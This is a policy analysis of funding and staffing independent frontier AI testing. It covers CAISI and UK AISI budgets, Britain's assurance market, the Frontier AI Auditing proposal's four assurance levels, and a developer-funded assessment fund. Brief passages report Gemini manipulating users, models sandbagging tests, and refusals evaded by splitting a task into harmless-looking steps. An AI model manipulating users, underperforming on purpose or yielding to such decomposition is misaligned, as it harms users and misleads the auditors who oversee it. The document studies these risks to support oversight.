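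Donors can influence a tester without paying for any test. A company could fund fellowships in a subject where its models do well and leave one where they do badly without staff. Fellows who hope to work for a donor afterwards might also hesitate to criticise it. AISI, the British institute, wrote in its early account that outside evaluators owe much of their legitimacy to having no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. A foundation that let donors direct their gifts would weaken that independence.

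CAISI, like METR, already depends on developers for access, and a developer that also supported its fellowship programme could withdraw both. The risk seems manageable if CAISI can do all its core testing without the foundation, developers' gifts go into a general pool, and no fellow assesses a donor's model. The risk would be much greater if Congress treated donations as a reason to keep appropriations at $10 million, since CAISI would then need its donors to function.

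Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. According to Transformer, the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. A budget of $84 million would have paid for more assessments, but CAISI still couldn't have published them. CAISI also had little influence over the government's decisions that summer to restrict models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and no federal official or company is legally required to act on its findings.

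### What Britain spends

Britain's AI Security Institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The annual budget is about $89 million at the exchange rate of October 2026, so Britain already spends slightly more than IFP wants for CAISI. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. That figure shows what the United States could afford, but it is a poor estimate of what the country needs to spend, because testing a model takes the same work whichever country pays.

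According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. If CAISI has about 33 people, the British institute has at least 100. Britain therefore appears to spend up to twice as much per employee, although American technical salaries are generally higher. Computing, grants and outside contracts probably explain much of the difference. If so, IFP's allowances for them may be too small.

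The October 2026 budget gave the British institute another £120 million, or $161 million by the conversion in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase depends on how many years the money has to cover. Spread over three years, it would raise annual spending to about £106 million, or $142 million.

The money was part of a package of more than £415 million for AI security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Most of the package is for work other than testing frontier models, including £165 million for a biosecurity initiative and £70 million for a centre that looks for cyber vulnerabilities. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the government also announced £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. Counting all these sums as money for testing would greatly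 exaggerate Britain's testing capacity.

The UK's biosecurity initiative, which is separate from the AI Security Institute, will receive up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. At list price, that is more than the government is contributing, though the credits probably cost the companies less. The initiative will have to judge biological risks that come partly from these companies' products, and replacing the credits with public money would more than double what the government spends on it.

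The output of the two institutes is harder to compare than their budgets. CAISI's 40 evaluations would have cost less than $1 million each even if they had used all of its roughly $40 million in appropriations and loans from 2024 to 2026, but their depth is unknown, so it is impossible to say whether that is good value. By the time of an early account of its work, the British institute had reported results for four large language models and run several pre-release tests. It also built Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which saves other testers from writing their own.

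More recent evidence comes from the developers' documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer. The difference in funding could explain this, but so could the restrictions on CAISI, whose findings may reach other agencies without appearing in a public document.

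### Reliance on outside experts

Even with more public money, these institutes would need outside help. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) argues that CAISI, the British institute and the EU's AI Office all have to subcontract or draw on outside expertise to meet even their basic mandates. Founders Pledge directs philanthropic donations, so it has an interest in finding gaps for donors to fill. But IFP's budget for a fully funded CAISI supports the claim, since it includes about $7 million a year for contracts and grants.

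Founders Pledge made five grants totaling about $1.16 million in the first half of 2026. Three of them, totaling $763,000, support testing. The largest was $500,000 to FAR.AI, a nonprofit that measures whether models will try to talk users into harmful beliefs. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would manipulate users into endorsing it. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for further tests for the EU's AI Office.

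Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for a six-month project on manipulation, also for the AI Office, before the office was due to receive new enforcement powers in August. The EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard of test results. Evaluators often get different scores from the same model on the same test because nobody has recorded the conditions, and the coalition has written a data standard to prevent this. CAISI has adopted the standard, so it benefits more clearly from this grant than from the others.

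The other two grants pay for political and organisational work. Future Matters received $301,600 to coordinate about 130 organisations, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge warned at the time that political support for those institutions had weakened and that the government could dismantle them quickly, but the October budget supported them instead.

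At $457,000 a person, the $763,000 for testing would employ fewer than two people at CAISI for a year. FAR.AI's work on Gemini shows that a specialist team with a budget of that size can change a developer's behaviour in a subject that a public institute hasn't had time to cover, but grants this small can't replace permanent staff who test every major release.

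## Britain's AI assurance market and its plan for a profession

Private firms could supply some of the testers that public institutes lack. In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its first survey of Britain's AI assurance market. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* estimated that the market had 524 firms with 12,572 employees and a gross value added (the value of what they produce minus the goods and services they buy in) of £1.01 billion. The estimates come from an economic analysis that DSIT commissioned, which Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* summarises.

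Gross value added (GVA) is smaller than revenue, and the two are easy to confuse. *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW, reported the £1 billion GVA figure as the firms' revenues.

The workforce of 12,572 is far larger than the headcount estimates for public testing, which run to hundreds, but most of these people do a different job.

### Who is in the count

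AI developers are the largest group, with 225 firms. Another 182 are diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 use AI and assure it in-house. Only 84 specialise in AI assurance, and most of those are small. The specialists produce £360 million of the £1.01 billion. DSIT doesn't give their headcount, but if they produce about as much per employee as the other firms, they employ roughly 4,500 people.

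Specialists and developers together employ 96 per cent of the workforce. Diversified firms and in-house adopters employ the remaining 500 or so people, about two or three per firm. Large consultancies would normally count as diversified firms, so they had very few people in Britain doing this work in 2024.

The count leaves out nonprofits, universities and research institutes because they don't sell commercial services. It would therefore exclude a British equivalent of METR or SecureBio, but could include a software company that checks its own product.

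DSIT also reports that the number of specialists rose from 17 to 84 in about two years. Some of that increase may reflect a more thorough search, since the earlier figure comes from a study of the whole AI sector. The department's later roadmap attributes a count of 161 "UK-based assurance firms" to the 2024 research but repeats the figure of 524 in its foreword, without reconciling the two.

Neither count shows how many people could test a frontier model, but what the firms sell suggests that the number is small. Some sell advice, training and help with procedures, and others sell technical tools for assessing AI systems. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. Smaller providers tend to offer governance audits, which examine how a company manages its AI and involve little hands-on testing. Nobody has measured what share of employees have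 the skills for frontier testing, but if it were one in a hundred, to take an illustrative figure, Britain would have about 125 such people, some of whom would work for developers.

### Certifying people, processes or firms

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) sets out the government's plan for improving this market. The first barrier it identifies is quality. Technical standards are still incomplete, so buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Some certificates in AI assurance existed at the time, but none came from an organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks certifiers and laboratories.

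A shortage of skills is another barrier. Firms told DSIT that they struggle to find people who understand machine learning as well as law and governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train AI auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. New testing methods are also slow to develop, because they need money and developers' cooperation, and the market offers little reward for providing either.

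The remaining barrier, access to information, matters most for frontier testing. Clients worry about exposing trade secrets and often don't know what an assurer needs to see. DSIT plans to map what information each kind of assurance requires and then write best-practice guidelines. These should help a willing client and its auditor agree on terms sooner, but a developer could still refuse access. AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted a more technical option, a secure environment in which an evaluator can examine a system without exposing confidential data.

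DSIT considered three ways to raise quality. One was to certify processes, such as a particular method of auditing for bias. This would make results more consistent between firms, and certificates based on international standards could help British firms sell abroad. But certification can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the expense. Certification also discourages firms from changing an approved method, which would be a serious problem in frontier testing, where new models can make a test obsolete within a year.

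Another option was for UKAS to accredit firms as competent and impartial. UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. Because the standard covers management, a certificate gives little evidence of what a particular model can do. DSIT concluded that accreditation would not have much effect soon because there were too few suitable standards.

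DSIT chose to start with individuals, who could earn a certificate by completing training or join a professional register by showing that their existing skills and experience meet a set standard. The department thought it was too early to set up a regulated profession, so it began with a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills required. AI auditors would probably come first because their work is relatively mature.

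Some practitioners would choose a different order. Shea Brown, founder of the assurance firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's interview-based article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that he would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell whether a company can do the work. Brown's order seems better for frontier testing. A developer that hands over a model without its safeguards has to trust the evaluator's security and internal controls, and certifying one employee can't establish that those are sound.

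### What the government had delivered by late 2026

The roadmap promised £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), a briefing from the Social Market Foundation think tank, had recommended £60 million, with £10 million for early-stage grants and £50 million for prizes and other payments that depend on results.

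Most of the £11 million fund may already have been awarded. In January 2026 DSIT awarded the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) £10.5 million, excluding VAT, to set up a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), shows that the department made the award without a competition and that the work runs from April 2026 to March 2030. According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, the centre forms part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only £500,000 would remain for other applicants. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund, which doesn't make clear whether the fund pays for the whole contract. techUK's *One year on* (2026), the trade association's programme for an event on 28 September, still described the fund as about to open for applications.

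The contract is worth about £2.6 million a year over four years, or 4 per cent of AISI's annual budget. At IFP's estimated cost per person for CAISI, it would pay for about eight people. The centre's staff will develop ways of measuring AI systems, including highly capable ones, and help companies check that their assurance products work. Their work could make other people's tests more reliable, but the centre will add little testing capacity of its own.

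The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, the body responsible for building the profession, took nine months to set up. The government launched it in June 2026, with BCS, the professional body for computing, leading it. Its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The founding members include UKAS, NPL, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. AISI isn't a founding member, although the consortium also has observers.

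In its first year the consortium is due to produce the code of ethics, a process for registering practitioners, the skills framework and requirements for access to information, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*. The consortium will also recommend data standards and ways for the profession to grow. In late September 2026 techUK described the code, the framework and the access work as under way, but nobody could yet qualify or register through the scheme.

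In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up DSIT, the department behind the plan, and divided its work among other departments, according to the analyst firm Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The plan may keep its political support, because Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, joined the Cabinet as AI minister.

### How an assurance profession forms

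A profession needs a shared body of knowledge, because examiners can't mark a candidate's answers until they agree on what a good answer is. AI assurance has only part of one. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help every client define what good performance means. This makes it hard to compare one firm's results with another's.

Once practitioners agree on the basics, qualifications can test whether newcomers have learned them. Supervised practice shows whether newcomers can apply what they learned with a real client, where documents are missing and staff may be unhelpful. Accreditation provides a check on the firms and examiners. A body also needs the power to discipline practitioners, since a code of ethics has little force if they can break it and keep working.

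Financial auditing in the United States went through all of this slowly. New York created the first licence for certified public accountants in 1896. The federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934 gave auditors a much larger role by requiring companies that sold shares to the public to publish audited accounts. In 1938 investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented much of its inventory, and that its auditors had never checked the inventory in person. In response, the profession made physical inventory checks standard the next year.

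Auditors largely policed themselves until the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a separate board to inspect the auditors of public companies and punish poor work. That was 106 years after the first licence and 69 years after the first federal securities law.

| What a profession needs | US financial auditing | British AI assurance, late 2026 |
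|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Detailed accounting and auditing standards | Some standards, many of them new and little used |
| Qualifications | State licences, from 1896 | Skills framework in preparation |
| Supervised practice | Work experience required for a licence | Firms train their own staff |
| Checks on firms | Inspections by a public board, under the 2002 act | A limited UKAS pilot, reported in 2025 |
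| Discipline | Loss of licence, fines and bans | Voluntary code in preparation |

Britain shouldn't need a century to build an AI assurance profession, because it can copy institutions that took accountants decades to invent. But if the consortium finishes its framework in June 2027, colleges spend a year writing courses, and trainees then study for a year and work under supervision for another, the first newcomers would not qualify until mid-2030. Experienced testers could register much sooner, but that would make them easier to find without increasing their number.

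The comparison with accounting also has limits. Fathom points out that a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books at a set date, while an AI system can change with every update. An AI auditor's knowledge will therefore go out of date faster, so a qualification earned in 2030 may need frequent renewal. It is also legally unclear who pays if a system passes an independent evaluation and later causes harm. Fathom argues that the risk of unlimited claims keeps evaluators out of the field, and Brown wants specialist insurance for them.

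### Forecasts of the market and evidence of demand

Official forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of nearly three. Frontier Economics calculated in 2024 that the British market could reach £6.53 billion if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even with many of today's obstacles. A year later DSIT's roadmap forecast £18.8 billion if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, but it didn't explain the calculation. BCS's announcement of the consortium includes both forecasts, quoting the £18.8 billion figure and a techUK director who expects the market to grow sixfold.

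The Social Market Foundation briefing is even more optimistic. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used a model by the investment firm Juniper Ventures in which the global market for AI assurance technology grows from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030. They assumed that Britain would win 8.5 per cent of it, matching its share of the cybersecurity market in 2022.

| Forecast for Britain | Published | What it measures | Growth it implies |
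|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion in 2035 | November 2024 | GVA | About 18 per cent a year |
| £18.8 billion in 2035 | September 2025 | GVA | About 30 per cent a year |
| £18 billion in 2030 | July 2024 | Revenue | Global market more than doubles every year |

The two figures of around £18 billion refer to different years and measure different things, so they do not support each other. Juniper's market also includes hardware security, labels for AI-generated content and tools for making AI systems follow their developers' goals. Many of these products barely existed in 2024. The briefing cites Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon Scientific as evidence of Britain's head start, but Gryphon was an American company. It had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing for biological and other risks.

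There is much less evidence of what customers actually buy. DSIT estimated that possible spending exceeded the market's turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, but this range is wide and does not measure actual purchases. In DSIT's survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94 per cent had heard of performance testing but only 35 per cent had heard of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. This low awareness probably limits demand for red teaming, which is central to frontier testing.

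Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways acknowledged that demand for some of the technologies was weak. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, January 2026) still reported limits on both supply and demand. techUK, however, says that demand is accelerating as investors, insurers and procurement teams ask for evidence of assurance. That may well be true, but techUK gives no sales figures and represents technology companies that could gain from a larger market.

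Even an accurate forecast of revenue wouldn't show how much testing Britain needs. Suppose a firm carries out 20 audits a year at £50,000 each. If a shortage of auditors lets it double its fee, its revenue rises from £1 million to £2 million, but it still completes 20 audits. Better software could make each audit so cheap that revenue falls while testing increases.

Revenue also depends on what customers will pay for, and much of the benefit of safety testing goes to other people. Frontier Economics lists these wider benefits among the reasons the market is smaller than it could be. A bank has a clear reason to check its loan model because it may be sued if the model discriminates. If a test stops a frontier model from helping someone make a biological weapon, the whole public benefits, but few of them will be the tester's customers.

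The £18.8 billion forecast depends on more British organisations using AI, which would give assurers more business systems to check but would not increase the number of frontier models.

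## A proposal for auditing frontier AI companies, and what it would take to staff it

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, is a plan for producing people who can audit companies like OpenAI or Anthropic. Growth in business assurance won't produce them by itself. Brundage and his co-authors define a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with secure access to non-public information check a developer's safety and security claims, and check its systems and practices against relevant standards. They say this kind of auditing doesn't really exist yet, though they count a few recent reviews as early examples of its lowest level.

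Stein and colleagues wanted public bodies to run the most sensitive tests. Brundage and his co-authors want private auditors to do most of the work while governments accredit them, set minimum requirements and punish negligence. They argue that governments struggle to match private salaries and keep up with the technology, and that spreading the work among several auditors makes politically motivated investigations less likely. CAISI's experience in 2026 supports both arguments, since it has had trouble recruiting and the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. But private auditors depend on developers for access and often for money.

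### The institute behind the proposal

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after leading its policy research, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) alongside the paper, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes as the institute's founding framework. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute is a nonprofit think tank working out how to make outside audits effective and universal. Its staff therefore shouldn't count as testing capacity, although their work may help others build it.

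At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to employ 14 people for two years, according to AllMind AI's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, a summary of Fortune's report on the launch. The full budget is about $464,000 per person per year, almost the same as IFP's estimate for CAISI. The money raised would have supported the full team for about 14 months.

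AVERI accepts free use of AI models from frontier developers but no cash, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Some of its donors still have an interest in its success, including the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI and could use audit results to set its terms.

Since the launch, AVERI's visible work has been on standards, training and advocacy. Its director of standards, Patricia Paskov, mentors research fellows with Brundage, according to MATS's *Patricia Paskov & Miles Brundage (AVERI)*. AVERI is also a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of eight research and evaluation organisations that includes METR and SecureBio. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers matters such as evaluators' access, independence and what they must disclose.

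### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor who tests only a frontier developer's best-known model can misjudge the company, because a good result for that model gives little information about the others. These developers keep many models at once, including research models they never release, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

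An audit's findings may also go out of date while the model stays the same, if the developer relaxes a filter or lets the model use a new tool. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together. For instance, a model may refuse a harmful request in a chat window but help with it when other software splits the job into many harmless-looking steps.

Security raises a similar problem. A developer might protect its public product well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards that the auditor had tested. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 happened during OpenAI's own safety testing, so an audit of OpenAI's released products would not have examined the controls that failed.

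Under the proposal, auditors would examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. A company that can't account for its computing power may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about. Governance covers who approves a release, how staff report problems and whether managers listen. Examining governance also helps auditors judge other evidence, because a safety report is less convincing if its author was under pressure to meet a launch date. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed the same shift from auditing models to auditing organisations, along with the weaknesses of California's and New York's AI laws.

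This wider scope requires auditors with a broader range of skills. SecureBio's virologists can test a model's knowledge of viruses, but checking release decisions and computing records requires people who can interview staff and trace documents. Accounting firms and consultancies already employ many such people.

### The four assurance levels

The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level specifies how deep the auditors' access is and how much confidence the audit supports. The level describes the strength of the evidence, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

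AAL-1, or limited assurance, usually takes a few weeks to a few months. One organisation examines one system. It queries several versions of the model and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. The auditors can read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering. They also see a limited set of internal documents and interview a few key staff. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

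Auditors at this level take most of the company's statements on trust. They can spot dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but they would probably miss an undisclosed model or a deliberate lie. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. Some well-known tests, such as SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5, have been shorter than an AAL-1 audit.

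An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They get partial access to the internal workings of several important systems, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and its unredacted safety arguments. They rerun some of the company's tests to see whether it reported the results fairly. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

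With this evidence, an auditor could say that the company followed its own release rules for a particular model, or catch a company that published only its best test results. But AAL-2 auditors examine samples, so a company that set out to deceive them could hide a problem in the parts they didn't sample. The proposal made AAL-2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and estimated that it could be ready by early to mid-2026.

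AAL-3, or high assurance, is closer to permanent supervision than to periodic inspection. The lead auditor stays for several years, has full access to every model, and can examine any system or decision. The auditor's staff review major training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen, and automatic monitoring alerts them to changes between reviews. An auditor at this level could state that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed size. The remaining risk is sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system.

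AAL-4, or very high assurance, assumes that the company may be using every available means to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced visits, inspect the computing hardware, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. They would also offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computing power. The proposal compares this level to the verification of arms control treaties and suggests that the United States and China might need it to trust each other's AI safety commitments. It describes AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of writing, and estimates that AAL-3 could be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

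### Staff, security and computing at each level

The proposal gives rough costs, "with very high uncertainty", but no staff numbers for any level. The table converts these costs into working time using AVERI's own figure of $464,000 per person per year.

| Level | Authors' cost estimate | Working time it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 per audit | 8–16 person-months |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more per audit | 26 person-months or more |
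| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | About 9 full-time staff, if the cost is $4 million |

These estimates are lower than those of the experts whom Stein and colleagues consulted, who thought a full evaluation of one new model would take 47 to 430 person-months, or about $1.8 million to $16.6 million at the same rate. Even the low end of that range is three times the cost of the most expensive AAL-1 audit. The experts were pricing much deeper testing, including studies with human participants, so both sets of figures could be reasonable. But a government or donor that budgeted for AAL-1 audits shouldn't expect the kind of testing the experts described.

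The estimates for the two highest levels are the least convincing. Nine people would struggle to follow every important decision at a large AI company while also covering biology, cybersecurity and the inner workings of its models. Both levels also share one estimate, although AAL-4 adds more teams, surprise inspections and hardware testing. The estimate of several million dollars a year is better read as a starting point.

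Security would become more expensive at each level, but the proposal gives no cost estimate. An AAL-1 auditor can do much of its work remotely through a programming interface. Deeper access may require company-issued laptops, supervised work at the developer's offices and background checks. At AAL-4, some auditors may need government security clearances. Dividing sensitive information among several teams would limit the damage from a leak, but each team would see less of the company.

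Secure computing environments like the one AISI and Anthropic piloted could replace some of these precautions. They can protect the evaluator's questions as well as the developer's model. MINT Research describes a trial of this approach on a biosecurity test, where the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes three Google DeepMind researchers as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts keeps a test out of a model's training data, but it doesn't help an auditor discover a model the company has kept hidden.

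The proposal doesn't include an estimate of computing costs either. It calls for auditors to have enough computing power to run large tests and repeat them, and says outside evaluators have a small fraction of what developers' own teams use. Automation and reusable tools could make audits cheaper over time, but according to the proposal, auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as the consequences of missing a problem grow.

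### Who could do this work now

Specialised nonprofits and government institutes probably employed only a few hundred people to assess frontier AI in January 2026, according to the paper. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

Evaluators also lose time to avoidable problems. The paper lists programming interfaces that fail after hours of testing, strict limits on how many questions an evaluator can ask, and developers that change the model halfway through a test. Having to start again reduces how much testing an evaluator can do with the same staff. Fixing these problems may be the cheapest way to get more testing, but only the developers can do it.

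The deepest outside assessments up to that point had relied on limited internal documents, some access to the model's chain of thought, versions of models without safeguards and, as far as the authors knew, a single staff interview. One of the paper's examples of an early AAL-1 audit is METR's review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR compared the full report with the public version, so it could say whether the redactions were reasonable.

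The proposal suggests that existing organisations could expand to cover most developers at the lower levels if they drew on people from neighbouring fields. If every frontier developer asked for the highest level, there wouldn't be enough auditors.

### Increasing the supply of auditors

The main proposal for growth is to let organisations combine their staff. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it couldn't do. For example, a large accounting firm could manage the project and review governance while a nonprofit tested for biological risks and a cybersecurity company attacked the developer's defences. This could expand capacity quickly because the large firms already have trained staff. It wouldn't increase the number of virologists, though, and several firms might hire the same small nonprofit.

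Auditors could also come from universities, where many graduate students and academics have the technical skills. Under the proposal, they would get extra training and be paid to work on audits. An accreditation programme would test basic knowledge of AI systems, auditing and ethics, with further qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work while they learned, which would bring in new auditors sooner than if everyone had to qualify first.

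The history of product testing offers some encouragement because it suggests that strong demand can create a large testing industry. Underwriters Laboratories began as a specialist and now puts its safety mark on about 22 billion products a year. A few big companies dominate the industry because they can use the same laboratories and accreditations for many kinds of product. A few big companies could also dominate AI auditing if large consultancies win the contracts and small evaluators become their subcontractors.

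The proposal is neutral between for-profit and nonprofit auditors, but its rules on independence may favour large firms. In other industries, a common guideline is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. A specialist that audited six frontier developers and charged each the same would get almost 17 per cent of its fees from each. A consultancy with thousands of other clients would easily meet the limit. The proposal acknowledges this problem and suggests that AI may need a higher threshold.

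Conflicts of interest also reduce the number of people available, because many frontier AI experts own shares in AI companies. The proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit. Others could join the team if they disclosed their holdings, and people who had recently left a developer could do narrow technical jobs.

Like Fathom, the authors worry that fear of lawsuits will keep auditors away, especially from the riskiest models, where outside checks would be most useful. They suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They oppose complete immunity because it could leave nobody responsible for harm that an audit should have prevented.

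The plan proposes that funders pay for public reports, at least quarterly, on how much auditing capacity exists, how fast it is growing and how good the audits are. Legislators could use those reports to avoid requiring more audits than competent people can do. The plan doesn't specify how many auditors the world needs or by when.

### Who should pay the auditor

When the audited company pays for its own audit, an auditor that upsets it risks losing the next contract. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it before Enron collapsed. The authors want payment to be independent of the audit's findings, but they don't think that is enough, because the auditor would still want to be hired again. At AAL-3, they require someone other than the audited company to pay.

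Their appendix lists several alternatives. Insurers could pay, and they would want accurate results because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But some already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. The authors think insurance is better suited to everyday failures of AI products than to the highly uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. Insurers might pay to test a bank's AI customer service agent and leave tests of biological weapons risks to others.

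Businesses that use AI in regulated or high-stakes work could also contribute. A hospital has good reason to want an honest audit of the model behind its diagnostic software. But it benefits just as much if another hospital pays, and it may care little about risks unrelated to medicine.

Auditors could instead be paid from a common fund. A regulator could run it, or an industry body or independent organisation could collect a levy from all developers. The sums needn't be large for the industry, since a levy of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion in revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than IFP wants for CAISI. Funders could also combine several of these methods.

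The proposal doesn't recommend any one alternative, because there is little evidence about how well they work. It calls for progress towards one by the end of 2026. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed who licenses and pays the auditors among the questions for the next Congress. Changing who pays auditors would also leave them dependent on developers for access.

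### Objections to the proposal

People may trust an audited company more than the audit justifies. In finance, the public often believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable confidence that the accounts are accurate. To counter this, the proposal calls for every report to state its assurance level, exclusions and assumptions, and for certificates to lapse when the system changes in an important way. These measures would help a careful reader, but a company could still advertise that it had passed an independent audit without mentioning that the audit was AAL-1. Requiring companies to state the level in any public claim about an audit would partly address this.

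Another concern is that the field isn't ready for standards. There are no widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI, and companies may learn to satisfy a checklist without becoming safer. The proposal acknowledges both problems. It calls for fixed goals with methods that change as models do, and for auditors to be free to choose their own tests and follow up anything unexpected. That freedom makes audits harder to game but also harder to compare, which is a problem when a company can choose the auditor whose methods suit it. To address this, the proposal recommends an oversight body, modelled on the US board that inspects financial auditors, which could repeat some audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would need staff with the same scarce skills as the auditors.

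Cost matters more for smaller developers. An AAL-1 audit would cost a company with $10 million in annual revenue 3 to 6 per cent of that revenue, but a company the size of OpenAI almost none of its revenue. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warned in September 2026 about "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from competition. The proposal covers only companies whose systems are within about a year of the best available, which spares most start-ups. The authors admit that some small companies might still abandon a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit, and they suggest letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. A small company with a very capable model can be as dangerous as a large one, so it would be a mistake to exempt companies based only on size, and safer to subsidise their audits.

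CDT also worries that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect civil rights. Brundage and his co-authors go beyond catastrophic risks to include harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots and AI-assisted self-harm, but discrimination isn't among their four main categories of risk.

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT paper, also argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast. The authors largely agree, saying that audits work only alongside clear standards and some reason to follow them, such as cheaper insurance, access to government contracts or a legal requirement. The draft Great American AI Act would have required frontier developers to hire licensed auditors, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* found nothing in the text requiring them to act on the auditors' recommendations.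 An aide to one of the bill's sponsors said the final version would require this.

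## A common fund paid into by AI developers

Brundage and his co-authors listed a common fund as one of several ways to stop AI companies from paying their own auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) had outlined one, the AI Assessment Fund, six months earlier in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They worried that many assessors are small enough to depend on a single company's contracts. Donations had helped fund assessors until then, but Koivula and Tlaie thought these were too small and unpredictable to support a growing field.

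The leading AI companies would supply most of the money, and philanthropists could add to it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the first members and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would decide which assessors qualify based on their security and their record in red teaming, and would approve a set of methods that could change with the technology.

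The nonprofit would choose and pay the assessor for each job, so a developer that disliked a report could not cancel the assessor's contract. Assessors would also have to stop assessing a company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

Koivula and Tlaie leave open how the nonprofit would choose among qualified assessors and how deeply it would test each model. They want assessors to have enough access to do the job, but a voluntary fund couldn't force a developer to provide it.

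### How much each developer would pay

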